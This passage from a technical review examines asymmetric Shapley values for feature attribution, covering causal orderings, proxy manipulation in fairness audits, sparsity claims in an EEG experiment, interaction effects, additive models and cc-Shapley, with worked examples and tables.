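| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | $(0,\,1)$ | 0 |
| A hidden factor causes both | $(0.4,\,0.6)$ | 0 |
| Each influences the other | $(0.4,\,0.6)$ | 0.8 |

An analyst who assumes the first structure when the second is true gives $x_1$ a credit of 0.8 when it should get none.

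The third row is a problem even for an analyst who knows the structure. Neither feature causes the other, so both orderings get equal weight and $x_1$ gets a credit of 0.4. Yet changing $x_1$ would not change $x_2$ or the prediction. The conditional value function gives the prediction we would expect after observing $x_1$, which differs from what we would expect after changing it. Heskes and colleagues therefore replace the value function with one based on interventions, which makes the third and fourth rows differ.

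A correct order can mislead in the same way when one feature affects another and a hidden factor influences both. Suppose raising $x_1$ by 1 raises $x_2$ by only 0.3, but a hidden common cause raises their correlation to 0.8. The causes-first credit of $x_1$ is still 0.8, more than twice its effect. In the gene example, the credit of $G$ equals its total effect only because nothing hidden influences both $G$ and $D$. This is a stronger assumption than knowing which comes first. It is easier to defend for sex in the census data than for gene expression, since few things influence both a person's sex and their later career.

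The outcome's position in the causal order matters too. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows this for models that predict a cause from its effects, and diagnosis is the standard case. In the paper's example, diabetes and a carbohydrate-rich breakfast both raise blood glucose, and a model predicts diabetes from glucose and breakfast. Diabetes affects 15% of patients. For a patient with a glucose level of 149 and a carbohydrate intake of 100, where the average intake is 60, the paper's formulas give a 91% chance of diabetes from glucose alone. Adding the breakfast lowers it to 47%, because the breakfast partly explains the high glucose. Knowing only the breakfast leaves the chance at 15%.

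The ordinary Shapley value credits breakfast with −22 percentage points and glucose with +54. The negative credit could be misread to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. The causes-first order puts breakfast before glucose, which changes the credits to 0 and +32. Martin and Haufe accept 0 as the correct credit for breakfast.

Their objection concerns causal chains. If $X$ influences $M$ and $M$ influences the outcome $Y$, a causes-first order reveals $X$ first and credits it with everything it predicts about $Y$. If the chain runs from $Y$ through $M$ to $X$, the order reveals $M$ first, and $X$ gets zero because it adds nothing to what $M$ predicts, even if it is as strongly related to $Y$ as before. One could defend the zero because a distant symptom is unimportant when a closer one is available. But a reader comparing the two credits has to know that the first measures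 what $X$ predicts alone and the second measures what it adds to $M$.

### Moving credit to a proxy

The errors so far come from ignorance, but someone with an interest in the result can also choose the order. Take the model $f=2x_1+x_3$ again, where $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$. Let $x_1$ be an applicant's sex, and let $x_2$ record whether they went to a boys' school or a girls' school, in a town where every school is one or the other. The model reads sex directly and never reads the school. At the input $(1,1,1)$, the conditional credits are:

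| Order | Sex | School | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex first | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| School first | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A lender who wants to hide the role of sex can declare school a resolving variable and put it first. If school is an exact copy of sex, sex then gets zero credit at every input, so a model that uses sex directly passes even the local version of the discrimination test. At a correlation of 0.99, sex still gets only 0.02, while school gets 1.98.

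The opposite manipulation is also possible. The model $2x_2+x_3$ has the same conditional game, so putting sex first makes it appear to get all the shared information from sex, even though it uses the school and not sex. The marginal credits differ between the two models and here don't depend on the order, so an auditor should ask for them as well.

Frye and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They say that users should include causal information only after a domain expert has verified it, because incorrect relationships would cancel the method's benefits. They don't consider this a flaw, since users of any method flexible enough to accept causal knowledge are responsible for getting that knowledge right. They also warn regulators against approving an algorithm just because it comes with an explanation.

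Expert review can catch a reversed causal arrow, but the lender in this example hasn't reversed one. Any expert would agree that sex determines which school a person in this town attends, and that fact is compatible with both the causes-first and causes-last orders in the first and last rows of the table. Whether school is an acceptable reason for a lending decision is a question of ethics and law, and an expert on causation has no special authority over it.

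The same issue arises in the admissions data without any bad faith. Gender gets about 3 points of accuracy when it comes first and none when department comes first, although both orders follow from the same correct causal graph. Publishing both numbers, and fixing the list of resolving variables before calculating the credits, would make it harder to choose an order to get a preferred result.

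## Whether the explanations are sparser and more fundamental

Frye and colleagues also claim that dropping symmetry can make explanations sparser when features are redundant, meaning that fewer features receive the credit. In an experiment on brain recordings, they call the resulting explanation "more fundamental to the sequential nature of the data". They define neither term, so whether they are right depends partly on how we measure sparsity and what we take "fundamental" to mean.

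### Counting the features that carry the credit

A simple measure of sparsity is the number of features it takes to reach 95% of the total credit, starting with the largest. In the main example, $f=2x_1+x_3$ with $x_2$ a copy of $x_1$, the conditional Shapley credits $(1,1,1)$ need three features and the credits $(2,0,1)$ need two. Because this count depends on an arbitrary cutoff, it helps to have a second measure, the effective number of features:

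$$\frac{\big(\sum_i\phi_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\phi_i^2}.$$

It equals $k$ when $k$ features share the credit equally and the rest get nothing. For $(1,1,1)$ it is 3, and for $(2,0,1)$ it is 1.8.

The Shapley value averages the credits from all orderings, which tends to even them out. Because squaring is convex, the Shapley value's sum of squared credits is never larger than the average of that sum over the individual orderings. At least one ordering is therefore at least as sparse as the Shapley value by the second measure. This is true whether or not the ordering reflects causes, so a sparse result is not evidence that an analyst chose the right order.

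A causes-first order can also spread the credit more widely. In the colorectal cancer data, van de Wiel and colleagues put genes before disease state. Their published credits give these effective numbers:

| Features | Equal weights | Genes before disease state |
|---|---|---|
| Five, with all gene variables as one feature | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Seven, with the three gene variables separate | 4.0 | 4.3 |

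The causes-first explanation is sparser if we treat the genes as one feature and less sparse if we don't. It moves much of the credit for disease state, which had the most of any feature under equal weights, to two gene variables that had little under equal weights. With the gene variables separate, four of the seven features are statistically significant at the 5% level when genes come first, compared with three under equal weights.

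### Two senses of "fundamental"

An explanation might be more fundamental because it credits root causes. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, describe a clear case from data valuation, where the players are training examples instead of features. If one example is a modified copy of another, its contribution largely derives from the original, so the original should come first. Heskes and colleagues cite theories that people tend to credit or blame the root cause most when events form a chain over time. They suggest an asymmetric version of their own method may be preferable when causation follows a clear temporal order.

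In the other sense, the explanation follows the order in which the data arrive, which is closer to what Frye and colleagues say about sequential data. The two senses agree if earlier observations cause later ones, but not if a single underlying process produces the whole sequence.

Even in the first sense, being fundamental can conflict with being sparse. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, use a causal chain $X_1\to X_2\to X_3\to Y$ in which each variable equals the one before it plus independent noise. The first feature and every noise term have variance 1. (The paper gives all three features variance 1, but only $X_1$ can have it.) The outcome has variance 4, of which the features explain 3:

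| Order | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal weights (Shapley) | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 | 2.2 |
| Causes last | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

One unit of variance enters the chain at each feature and passes to all the later ones. All three features therefore carry the unit from $X_1$, the last two carry the unit from $X_2$, and only $X_3$ carries its own. The Shapley value splits each unit equally among the features that carry it, so $X_2$ gets $1/3+1/2=5/6$. A causes-first order credits each unit to the feature where it enters, and a causes-last order credits all three to $X_3$. The causes-last explanation is the sparsest but gives the root cause $X_1$ no credit, and the causes-first explanation, which favours root causes, is less sparse than the Shapley value.

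Causes-first credit is sparse when the first cause nearly determines everything after it. If the noise added at $X_2$ and $X_3$ has variance 0.01 instead of 1, the causes-first credits are $(1,0.01,0.01)$, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature about a third of the total. But the causes-last credits are even sparser, at $(0,0,1.02)$.

With partial causal knowledge, the sparsity can depend on choices that the knowledge doesn't settle. The method of Lee and colleagues combines the known relationships with the feature weights of Kalai and Samet, so a larger weight makes a feature tend to arrive later where the relationships allow it. They recommend "priority sweeping", which means varying one feature's weight to see how much the credits change. Suppose we know only that $X_1$ causes $X_2$, and we vary the weight of $X_3$ while the other weights stay at 1. Their formula gives:

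| Weight of $X_3$ | Credits | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | $(0,\,0,\,3)$ | 1 |
| 1/3 | $(0.36,\,0.14,\,2.5)$ | 1.4 |
| 1 | $(0.67,\,0.33,\,2)$ | 2.0 |
| 3 | $(0.9,\,0.6,\,1.5)$ | 2.6 |
| Very large | $(1,\,1,\,1)$ | 3 |

Every row is consistent with the one relationship we know, yet the effective number ranges from 1 to 3.

### The EEG experiment

Frye and colleagues' main evidence for sparser explanations comes from electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. Each recording lasts one second and contains 178 readings. Most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds, so a recording shows a seizure either throughout or not at all. They trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, to tell these cases apart. About 80% of the recordings belonged to the larger class, and the network classified 98.3% of the test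 recordings correctly.

They then computed global ASVs in time order. Only one of the $178!$ orderings has any weight, so each reading gets credit for the accuracy it adds to the earlier ones. The credit per reading fell roughly a hundredfold after the first 25 readings, while the ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole series. Frye and colleagues explain the difference by symmetry. Each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of continuous brain activity, so no part of it is systematically more predictive than another, and Shapley values must spread the credit across the series.

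A hundredfold drop doesn't determine how many readings carry 95% of the credit. Suppose the credit falls by a constant percentage from each reading to the next over the first 25 readings, then stays at a hundredth of its starting level. The other 153 readings would hold about a fifth of the total, and it would take 141 readings to reach 95%, not far below the 170 needed with an even split. But the effective number would be only 17, compared with 178 for the even split. Whether the explanation counts as very sparse or only slightly sparse therefore depends on the measure.

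The EEG experiment also changed the value function at the same time as it dropped symmetry. The Shapley values used the marginal value function, while the ASVs, according to the appendix, used the conditional one, with a second neural network filling in the missing readings. The census experiment separated the two effects by including conditional Shapley values, which the EEG experiment lacks.

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a recording has $T$ readings that are always equal, with mean zero, and the model outputs their average. When every reading is 1, the credits are:

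| Value function | Equal weights | Time order |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $1/T$ each | $1/T$ each |
| Conditional | $1/T$ each | 1 for the first reading, 0 for the rest |

Neither change alone concentrates the credit.

Conditional Shapley values would probably have been spread out in the EEG data too, since nearly interchangeable readings get nearly equal credit. Frye and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible, but the contrast between a hundredfold drop and a less than tenfold variation doesn't isolate the effect of dropping symmetry.

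Several time-series methods leave this question open because they average over random orders. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) treats groups of variables over segments of time as players and samples random permutations of them. *TempShap* (2026) uses ordinary Shapley values to credit each variable at each time step of a forecasting model, and replaces missing values with their training averages. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026), which concerns models that find where actions start and end in a video, averages over many contexts because a moment's contribution depends on which other moments the model is given. Adding moments in time order would measure each one in a single context, with everything earlier known and everything later unknown. That is more suitable for an alarm that has to react as readings come in than for a model that analyzes a finished recording.

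### Why the credits add up to accuracy

Time-ordered credits do have a precise meaning, which ordinary Shapley values lack. Let $A(t)$ be the accuracy of guessing labels according to the model's probabilities when only the first $t$ readings are known. The credit of reading $t$ is $A(t)-A(t-1)$, so the credits of the first $t$ readings sum to

$$[A(1)-A(0)]+[A(2)-A(1)]+\dots+[A(t)-A(t-1)]=A(t)-A(0).$$

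The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the accuracy gained from the first $t$ readings. Cumulative Shapley values don't have this property. If all 178 readings were copies of one another, the first 25 would get only 14% of the credit under equal weights, even though the first one alone would supply all the information.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* reports an objection from earlier work by Verdinelli and Wasserman that the size of a Shapley value doesn't correspond to anything tangible, such as a percentage of explained variance. A time-ordered credit answers this objection because it is the accuracy that one more reading adds.

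However, $A(t)$ describes the original network with the later readings averaged out, not a new network trained on only the first $t$ readings. The two agree if each network outputs the true probability of a seizure given its inputs, because averaging the original network's output over the later readings then gives the true probability given the first $t$.

Real networks are not perfect, so Frye and colleagues checked the agreement. For each $t$, they trained five new networks on the first $t$ readings, using the same design as the original, for a total of 890 training runs. They report that the accuracies of these networks closely match the cumulative ASVs, but they don't quantify the match. This is good evidence that their conditional averages were accurate enough for this purpose.

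The sparsity is not evidence for time order, because in any single order the credits of the readings added first sum to their combined predictive value. If no part of a recording is more predictive than another, the last 25 readings should work about as well as the first 25. Reversing the order would then concentrate the credit on readings 154 to 178, and the result would be similarly sparse.

The early readings also aren't root causes of the seizure, which typically began before the recording did. If the recording had started a little over half a second later, reading 100 would have come first and received much more credit, although nothing about the brain or the reading would have changed. The explanation is fundamental only in that it follows the order of the data within each recording.

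### What concentrated credit allows us to conclude

The EEG result suggests that the first 25 readings, or about 0.14 seconds, are nearly enough to detect a seizure in these data. This is useful for choosing how much data a detector should collect before it makes a decision.

But it doesn't follow that the network ignores the other 153 readings. As with the two copies in the main example, conditional credits can't show which of the $T$ equal readings a model uses. If a model used only the last one, the credit under time order would still go to the first, while the marginal credits would be just as sparse and would correctly go to the last.

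In the EEG experiment, the baseline marginal Shapley values stay substantial across the whole series, which suggests that the network does use the later readings. If an electrode came loose after 0.14 seconds, the faulty readings could therefore change the network's output, although they wouldn't affect a network trained only on the first 25 readings. A sparse explanation based on those 25 readings would not show this risk.

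### Using the credits to select features

Frye and colleagues also recommend ASVs for feature selection, which means finding a smaller set of inputs that predicts nearly as well. We put the features we want to keep, $U$, before the candidates for removal, $V$. The credits of $V$ then add up to the accuracy with all the features minus the accuracy with $U$ alone, which estimates what we would lose by dropping $V$. This requires no retraining, and in the EEG data a single order gives the estimate for every possible cutoff in time.

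The estimate needs only those two accuracies, so dividing the credit of $V$ among its members doesn't help with the decision to drop all of them. An analyst who uses a single order also tests only the sets it passes through. In the chain $X_1\to X_2\to X_3\to Y$, the causes-first order starts with $X_1$, then adds $X_2$, then $X_3$, and each step adds one unit of explained variance. An analyst who looked only at this order would keep all three features, although $X_3$ alone explains just as much. The causes-last order starts with $X_3$ and so shows this at the first step, which makes it better for selecting features here, even though it gives the root cause no credit.

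Ordinary Shapley values also have problems when used for feature selection. In *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021), Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen use toy examples to argue that the axioms can work against its purpose. Symmetry is probably one of these axioms, since it gives two copies of a feature equal credit when we want to keep one and drop the other. ASVs have an advantage if their order puts one copy before the other, which breaks the tie. But the causes-first order in the census experiment doesn't separate marital status from household relationship.

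Dropping symmetry doesn't by itself remove the credit of conditionally redundant features. In the chain, $X_1$ and $X_2$ add nothing once $X_3$ is known, but together they get 39% of the Shapley credit, and the causes-first order raises their share to 67%. (Zheng and Raskutti instead score each feature by the least it adds in any context.)

Dropping a feature because its credit is zero can also be a mistake. In Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, breakfast gets zero credit because it comes before glucose, yet dropping it would raise the patient's predicted chance of diabetes from 47% to 91%. Zero credit justifies removing a feature only if the feature comes after everything we intend to keep.

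## When a fixed order credits the wrong feature

In the diabetes example, knowing about a patient's breakfast helps to predict diabetes only if we also know the glucose level. The causes-first order puts glucose second, so glucose gets all the credit for what the two measurements reveal together. Whenever two features are worth more together than separately, any fixed order takes credit away from the one that comes first, even though putting a feature first is supposed to favour it. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, work out when this happens.

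### The second feature takes the interaction

Kelen and colleagues study regression, where the outcome $T$ is a number, and assume that the model's conditional averages match those of the outcome. Since local credits average to zero over the data, they measure features by the variance they explain:

$$L(X_1)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[T\mid X_1]\big),\qquad W(X_1;X_2)=L(X_1,X_2)-L(X_1)-L(X_2).$$

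$L(X_1)$ is the variance that the best prediction from $X_1$ alone explains, and $W$ is the interaction between $X_1$ and $X_2$. If $X_1$ comes first, it gets credit for $L(X_1)$, and $X_2$ gets the rest, $L(X_2)+W$. The Shapley value gives half of $W$ to each feature, but a fixed order gives all of it to the second. In a longer ordering, each feature gets what it explains alone plus its interaction with everything before it.

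When $W$ is negative, the features overlap, and the fixed order subtracts the whole overlap from the second feature's credit. This is the intended result if the second feature is a copy of the first. When $W$ is positive, the second feature gets more credit than it would for what it explains alone.

Take two independent features that follow a standard normal distribution, and let $T=(2X_1+2X_2)^2$. This expands to $4X_1^2+4X_2^2+8X_1X_2$, whose three parts are uncorrelated and have variances of 32, 32 and 64. Each feature alone explains its own square, but the product requires both. The credits add up to 128 under every order:

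| Order | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ first | 32 | 96 |
| Equal weights (Shapley) | 64 | 64 |
| $X_2$ first | 96 | 32 |

The features play identical roles, but a fixed order gives one three times the credit of the other. For $T=X_1X_2$, neither feature explains anything alone, so the one that comes second in the order gets all the credit. In both cases the features are interchangeable but not redundant, so an analyst who drops the symmetry axiom to handle redundant features also loses its guarantee of equal credit for features like these.

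Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. An engineer looking for the root causes of a fault would be wrong to conclude from $T=X_1X_2$ that $X_1$ doesn't matter. But suppose a college admits only men to department 1 and only women to department 2, and equal numbers of men and women apply to each. The admissions test described earlier puts department first, so gender gets all the credit. That is right for a test of discrimination, because gender decides the outcome within each department. Kelen and colleagues warn that joint effects lead to disproportionate credits in causes-last orders, but this test needs that disproportionate credit to show the full effect of gender within departments.

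### When a causal order backfires

The features in these two formulas are independent, so a causes-first rule wouldn't order them, and the order would have to come from something else, such as time. Kelen and colleagues also give a causal version, in which $X_2=X_1+2Z$, $Z$ is independent standard normal noise, and $T=(X_1+X_2)^2$. This equals $(2X_1+2Z)^2$, so putting $X_1$ first again gives 32 to $X_1$ and 96 to $X_2$, which they also consider incorrect.

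In this version, however, $X_2$ alone explains 103.68, so $W$ is $-7.68$. Putting $X_1$ first does favour it, since it would get only 24.32 if it came last. Most of the credit goes to $X_2$ because the noise $Z$ enters there, and $X_1$ carries no information about $Z$.

A causal order can still backfire. Suppose $X_1$ causes $X_2$, both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. If $T=X_1X_2$, each feature alone explains $2\rho^2$ and the two together explain $1+\rho^2$, so $W=1-3\rho^2$. The credits with $X_1$ first are:

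| Correlation | $W$ | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.92 | 1.28 | 0.36 |

When the correlation is below about 0.58, the cause gets less credit if it comes first than if it comes last. The order works as intended only when the features share enough information to outweigh their joint effect.

In real data, a feature can get substantial credit even when it is strongly correlated with one earlier in the order. Kelen and colleagues used statistics on 2,215 American communities to predict the rate of violent crime. Two of their features, the share of the population aged 12 to 29 and the share of males who had never married, had a correlation of 0.79. The age share alone explained 7.58% of the variance in the crime rate and the never-married share alone explained 9.22%, but together they explained 22.70%. If the age share comes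 first, the never-married share gets credit for the remaining 15.12 percentage points, well above what it explains alone. These figures are imprecise because the test set had only about 220 communities.

A simple check is to move a feature earlier in the order and see whether its credit rises. In the colorectal cancer data of van de Wiel and colleagues, putting the genes first raised their credit and lowered that of disease state. This suggests that overlap outweighed any joint effects.

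### Overlap and joint effects can cancel

The sign of $W$ shows only which of the two is larger. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, study the same quantity, which they call the cooperative impact, and split it into parts. They first write the best prediction from both features as

$$\mathbb{E}[T\mid X_1,X_2]=g_1(X_1)+g_2(X_2)+h(X_1,X_2),$$

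where $g_1+g_2$ is the closest approximation that adds up separate functions of the features and $h$ is whatever remains. They then prove that

$$W=\mathrm{Var}(h)-\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[g_1\mid X_2]\big)+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[g_2\mid X_1]\big)\Big]-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1,g_2).$$

The first term is the variance that only a joint effect can explain. The bracket measures how well each feature predicts the other's contribution, so it lowers $W$ when the features overlap. The covariance can have either sign, depending on whether the two contributions tend to rise and fall together.

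In one of their examples, the outcome is $X_1+X_2+\sqrt6\,X_1X_2$, and the features are normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The joint effect accounts for 26% of the variance, but the overlap cancels it exactly, so each feature alone explains half the variance and $W$ is zero. The same is true for the outcome $X_1+X_2$ with independent features. The global game is the same in both cases, so every order gives each feature half the credit. An analyst who finds that the order makes no difference therefore can't conclude that the features are unrelated.

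For the crime data, we can estimate the two parts from another model Kelen and colleagues trained, which has no joint effects and explained 10.83% of the variance. The joint effect therefore contributes $22.70-10.83=11.87$ points, and the overlap subtracts 5.97 from what the features explain separately. The overlap is substantial, but the interaction is still positive, at 5.90, because the joint effect is larger.

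After separating the parts, we could use the order to assign only the overlap and split the joint effect equally, so that neither feature is penalized for an effect they produce together. With age first, age would get $7.58+5.94=13.5$ points and marriage $3.25+5.94=9.2$. But the result wouldn't be an asymmetric Shapley value. It wouldn't even be a function of the game alone, since the two outcomes in König and colleagues' example have the same game but different joint effects.

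### Restricting the model to a sum

Kelen and colleagues propose removing the joint effects from the model. A generalized additive model predicts with a sum $f_1(X_1)+\dots+f_n(X_n)$. Each function can have any shape, but no term combines two features. They mostly use boosted decision trees and restrict each tree to one feature or one predefined group of features.

Let $L^r$ and $W^r$ be the same measures as before, but calculated with the best additive prediction. Two theorems describe what the restriction achieves:

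- Theorem A: if $X$ and $Y$ are independent, then $L^r(X,Y)=L^r(X)+L^r(Y)$. The order no longer affects their credits.
- Theorem B: if $F_X+F_Y$ is the best additive prediction from two groups of features, then $W^r\le-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(F_X,F_Y)$. If the two contributions don't tend to move in opposite directions, the later group gets at most what it explains alone.

The proof of Theorem B starts with the variance that $F_X+F_Y$ explains, which is the sum of what $F_X$ and $F_Y$ explain separately, minus $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(F_X,F_Y)$. $F_X$ can't explain more than the best additive prediction from the first group alone, and $F_Y$ can't explain more than the best one from the second. The formula of König and colleagues leads to the same bound for two features, because without $h$ the bracket can only lower $W$.

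For $T=(2X_1+2X_2)^2$, the additive model gives each feature a credit of 32 and leaves 64 unexplained. For $T=X_1X_2$, it explains nothing and gives both features zero, even though together they determine the outcome. Kelen and colleagues report the unexplained part separately and don't divide it among the features. In the crime data, the additive model reverses the effect of the order, since marriage now gets only 3.25 points when it comes after age.

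Theorem B allows exceptions when the covariance is negative. Kelen and colleagues construct one from two independent standard normal variables, $A$ and $B$:

$$X_1=0.1A+B,\qquad X_2=0.1A-B,\qquad T=A.$$

Each feature alone explains only about 1% of the variance, because $B$ varies much more than $A$. Adding the features cancels $B$, so $5X_1+5X_2$ predicts $T$ perfectly. Whichever feature comes second in the order therefore gets about 99% of the credit, even though the model is linear and hence additive.

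They consider this example unnatural because both features contain the same dominant noise. König and colleagues have a more ordinary one. Students gain four exam points for doing their homework and two for attending a review session. Half of the students do each, but those who did the homework tend to skip the session, and only a quarter of the students do both or neither. Someone who knows only whether a student attended can't predict the result, because the two points from the session offset the lower average homework score. The credits for explaining the variance of 3 are:

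| Order | Homework | Review session |
|---|---|---|
| Homework first | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Review session first | 3 | 0 |

If doing the homework leads students to skip the session, a causes-first order puts homework first. Homework then gets a credit of 2.25 instead of the 3 it would get if it came last. Using an additive model doesn't change this, because the exam points are already a sum.

Kelen and colleagues looked for such cases among pairs of features in four public data sets and found none. In the air-pollution data, some pairs at first had positive interactions without the negative covariance that Theorem B requires. Poorly trained single-feature models had caused these anomalies, which disappeared after a correction. They conclude that these relationships are uncommon in practice.

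König and colleagues found two features whose effects can cancel in data on 6,496 wines. Sugar makes wine denser, but sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, which cancel unless we know both. A causal order would put sugar before density and give it little credit, because sugar explains little alone. Additive models reduce the risk of crediting the wrong feature, but an analyst still has to check for contributions that work against each other.

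### What additive models leave unexplained

The restriction also makes predictions less accurate, by an amount that varies greatly between data sets. Kelen and colleagues' results correspond to these shares of explained variance:

| Outcome | One feature per term | Groups of features | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 59.4% | 61.4% | 62.0% |
| Air pollution | 16.7% | 26.6% | 37.5% |
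| Superconductor critical temperature | 82.3% | 88.1% | 90.2% |
| Garment workers' productivity | 38.5% | 42.4% | 44.7% |
| Mobile download speed | – | 52.8% | 55.8% |

The additive model for air pollution loses more than half of the explained variance. The model for crime loses less than three points, although the restriction halved what age and marriage explained together. The other 122 features evidently make up for most of that loss.

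Grouping the features recovers some accuracy because the model can use joint effects within a group. The credit then belongs to the group as a whole. For crime and download speed, the groups in the table follow the meaning of the features, such as income or education. In the other data sets they are random, so they show what grouping does for accuracy but wouldn't make a useful explanation. (Random groups of six explained 62.6% of the variance in crime, slightly more than the unrestricted model, so differences of about a point aren't reliable.)

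An additive model's credits describe how that model's features predict the outcome, so they can't explain a decision that a different, unrestricted model has already made.

The data on mobile download speed, from a telecommunications network, are the largest test of a causal order. They contain over 19 million records. Experts drew a causal graph of ten groups of features, such as radio spectrum, the load on each cell and the quality of the radio channel. Kelen and colleagues averaged over the orders that put causes first. The credits divide up the 52.07 by which the unrestricted model reduces the variance:

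| Group | Unrestricted model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Cell load | 15.38 | 15.08 |
| Spectrum | 14.10 | 14.10 |
| Device capabilities | 5.55 | 5.16 |
| Channel quality | 4.99 | 5.26 |
| Load on neighbouring cells | 4.08 | 3.15 |
| Interference | 3.76 | 3.47 |
| Dimensioning | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| Other three groups | 2.63 | 2.21 |
| Unassigned joint effects | – | 2.80 |

Joint effects make up only about 5% of the total but nearly half of the credit for dimensioning. Kelen and colleagues suggest that experts can use such differences to find unexpected interactions in the network.

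The small differences don't support their further inference that the causal order is correct and that there are no confounders. The 2.80 is the difference in accuracy between two complete models, so it would be the same under any order. The credits in the two columns would also agree under a reversed order if the outcome were simply a sum of overlapping features. Small differences show that joint effects are weak, but they don't help identify which feature causes which.

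Classifiers raise a further difficulty, because the effects of features on a probability rarely add up. Suppose two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the log-odds of an outcome (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$) are $-6+4x_1+4x_2$. The probability is 0.2% if both features are 0, 12% if one of them is 1, and 88% if both are. When both are 1, a fixed order gives the first feature 22 percentage points and the second 38. If we explain the log-odds instead, each gets 2 in either order. Kelen and colleagues therefore recommend explaining log-odds. Frye and colleagues explained probabilities in their census, admissions and EEG experiments, so some of the interactions that their orders assigned may result from using probabilities.

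### When the features are effects of the outcome

An analyst sometimes wants to give the second feature the whole interaction. In Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, glucose is a collider, a common effect of breakfast and diabetes. Breakfast gets misleading negative credit only when it comes after glucose. The causes-first order avoids this by putting breakfast before glucose.

Martin and Haufe want to explain the disease rather than the model, so they make one change to the asymmetric Shapley value, replacing the model's output $f(X)$ with the outcome $Y$ in the conditional averages. If the model is the best possible predictor, this doesn't change the numbers, because averaging either $f(X)$ or $Y$ over the unknown features gives $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S]$, but it does change their interpretation. At the same glucose level, a larger breakfast correctly lowers the model's estimate, so the negative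 credit accurately describes how the model works, even though it is misleading about what causes diabetes.

Their own method, cc-Shapley (short for "causal context"), keeps equal weights on all orderings and changes what it means to know the earlier features. If $S$ is the set of features that come before $X_j$, the feature gets credit for

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,do(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S)].$$

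We observe $X_j$ but set the features in $S$ by hand, which cuts them off from their usual causes. If we set a patient's glucose artificially, it no longer depends on the meal or the disease, so breakfast gets zero credit in both orders. Nothing in the example influences breakfast, so setting it has the same effect as observing it, and glucose keeps its ordinary Shapley credit of 54 percentage points. The credits therefore total 54 points, but the prediction is only 32 points above the average, so the method gives up the efficiency axiom, as Martin and Haufe acknowledge. The asymmetric credits of 0 and 32 sum to the correct total.

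Copies cause the same problem. Suppose $x_1$ causes both its copy $x_2$ and the outcome $2x_1+x_3$. At an input of ones, the credits are $(2,1,1)$, which add up to 4 for a prediction of 3. The original keeps its full credit even when the copy comes first, because setting the copy by hand reveals nothing about the outcome. (A lemma in the paper would allow us to replace setting $x_2$ with observing it here, leaving nothing for $x_1$ to add. It overlooks the case in which the feature under study is itself the common cause.)

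Martin and Haufe prefer their method because, as mentioned earlier, asymmetric Shapley values treat chains of causes and chains of effects differently. To see by how much, let $M$ lie between $X$ and the outcome $Y$. Suppose all three are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, neighbours in the chain have a correlation of 0.8, and $X=M=1$. The joint distribution is then the same whichever way the chain runs, but the credits are not:

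| Chain | Asymmetric: $X$ | Asymmetric: $M$ | cc-Shapley: $X$ | cc-Shapley: $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X\to M\to Y$ | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| $Y\to M\to X$ | 0 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

The asymmetric credit of $X$ drops from 0.64 to zero because the causes-first order puts $M$ first in the second chain. The cc-Shapley credit of $X$ doesn't change, since it always includes a term for what $X$ predicts alone. But the credit of $M$ does change, so cc-Shapley also depends on the direction of the chain.

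Reversing the order for features that are effects of the outcome would make the asymmetric credits in the two chains agree. But in the diabetes example, it would put glucose first, giving glucose +76 points and breakfast −44, which is worse than the ordinary Shapley values. Neither putting causes first nor putting them last gives the results Martin and Haufe want in both cases.

A simpler way to avoid colliders might be to score each feature only on what it predicts alone. Martin and Haufe reject this because it would give no credit to features that are informative only together. Their example is the product of two independent features that are 0 or 1, but this doesn't quite work, because learning that one feature is 1 raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2. The example works if the features are 1 or $-1$ instead.

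In a second synthetic example, a higher body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, from 12% at an index of 25 to 27% at 35. A high index also raises blood sugar directly, so it can explain a high reading besides diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values give a high index negative credit, while cc-Shapley credits it with exactly what it predicts alone. A causes-first asymmetric value would do the same, because body mass index comes before both blood-sugar measurements.

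The evidence from real data is more limited. Martin and Haufe predicted the level of one protein in a cell from the levels of seven others. By itself, a high level of the protein PKC predicts a slightly higher level of the target, but its ordinary Shapley credits were mixed or negative. Its cc-Shapley credits stayed slightly positive. These data include no independent measure of the correct credits, so the result shows that cc-Shapley removes the reversal but not that the reversal was wrong.

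An asymmetric Shapley value can use a single known causal relationship, but cc-Shapley requires the whole causal graph, including the outcome, and assumes that there are no hidden common causes. In an experiment with 3,000 random linear systems, Martin and Haufe used an existing algorithm to infer the graph from the data. The algorithm couldn't have told cause from effect if the noise had been normally distributed.

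## What it costs to compute order-restricted values

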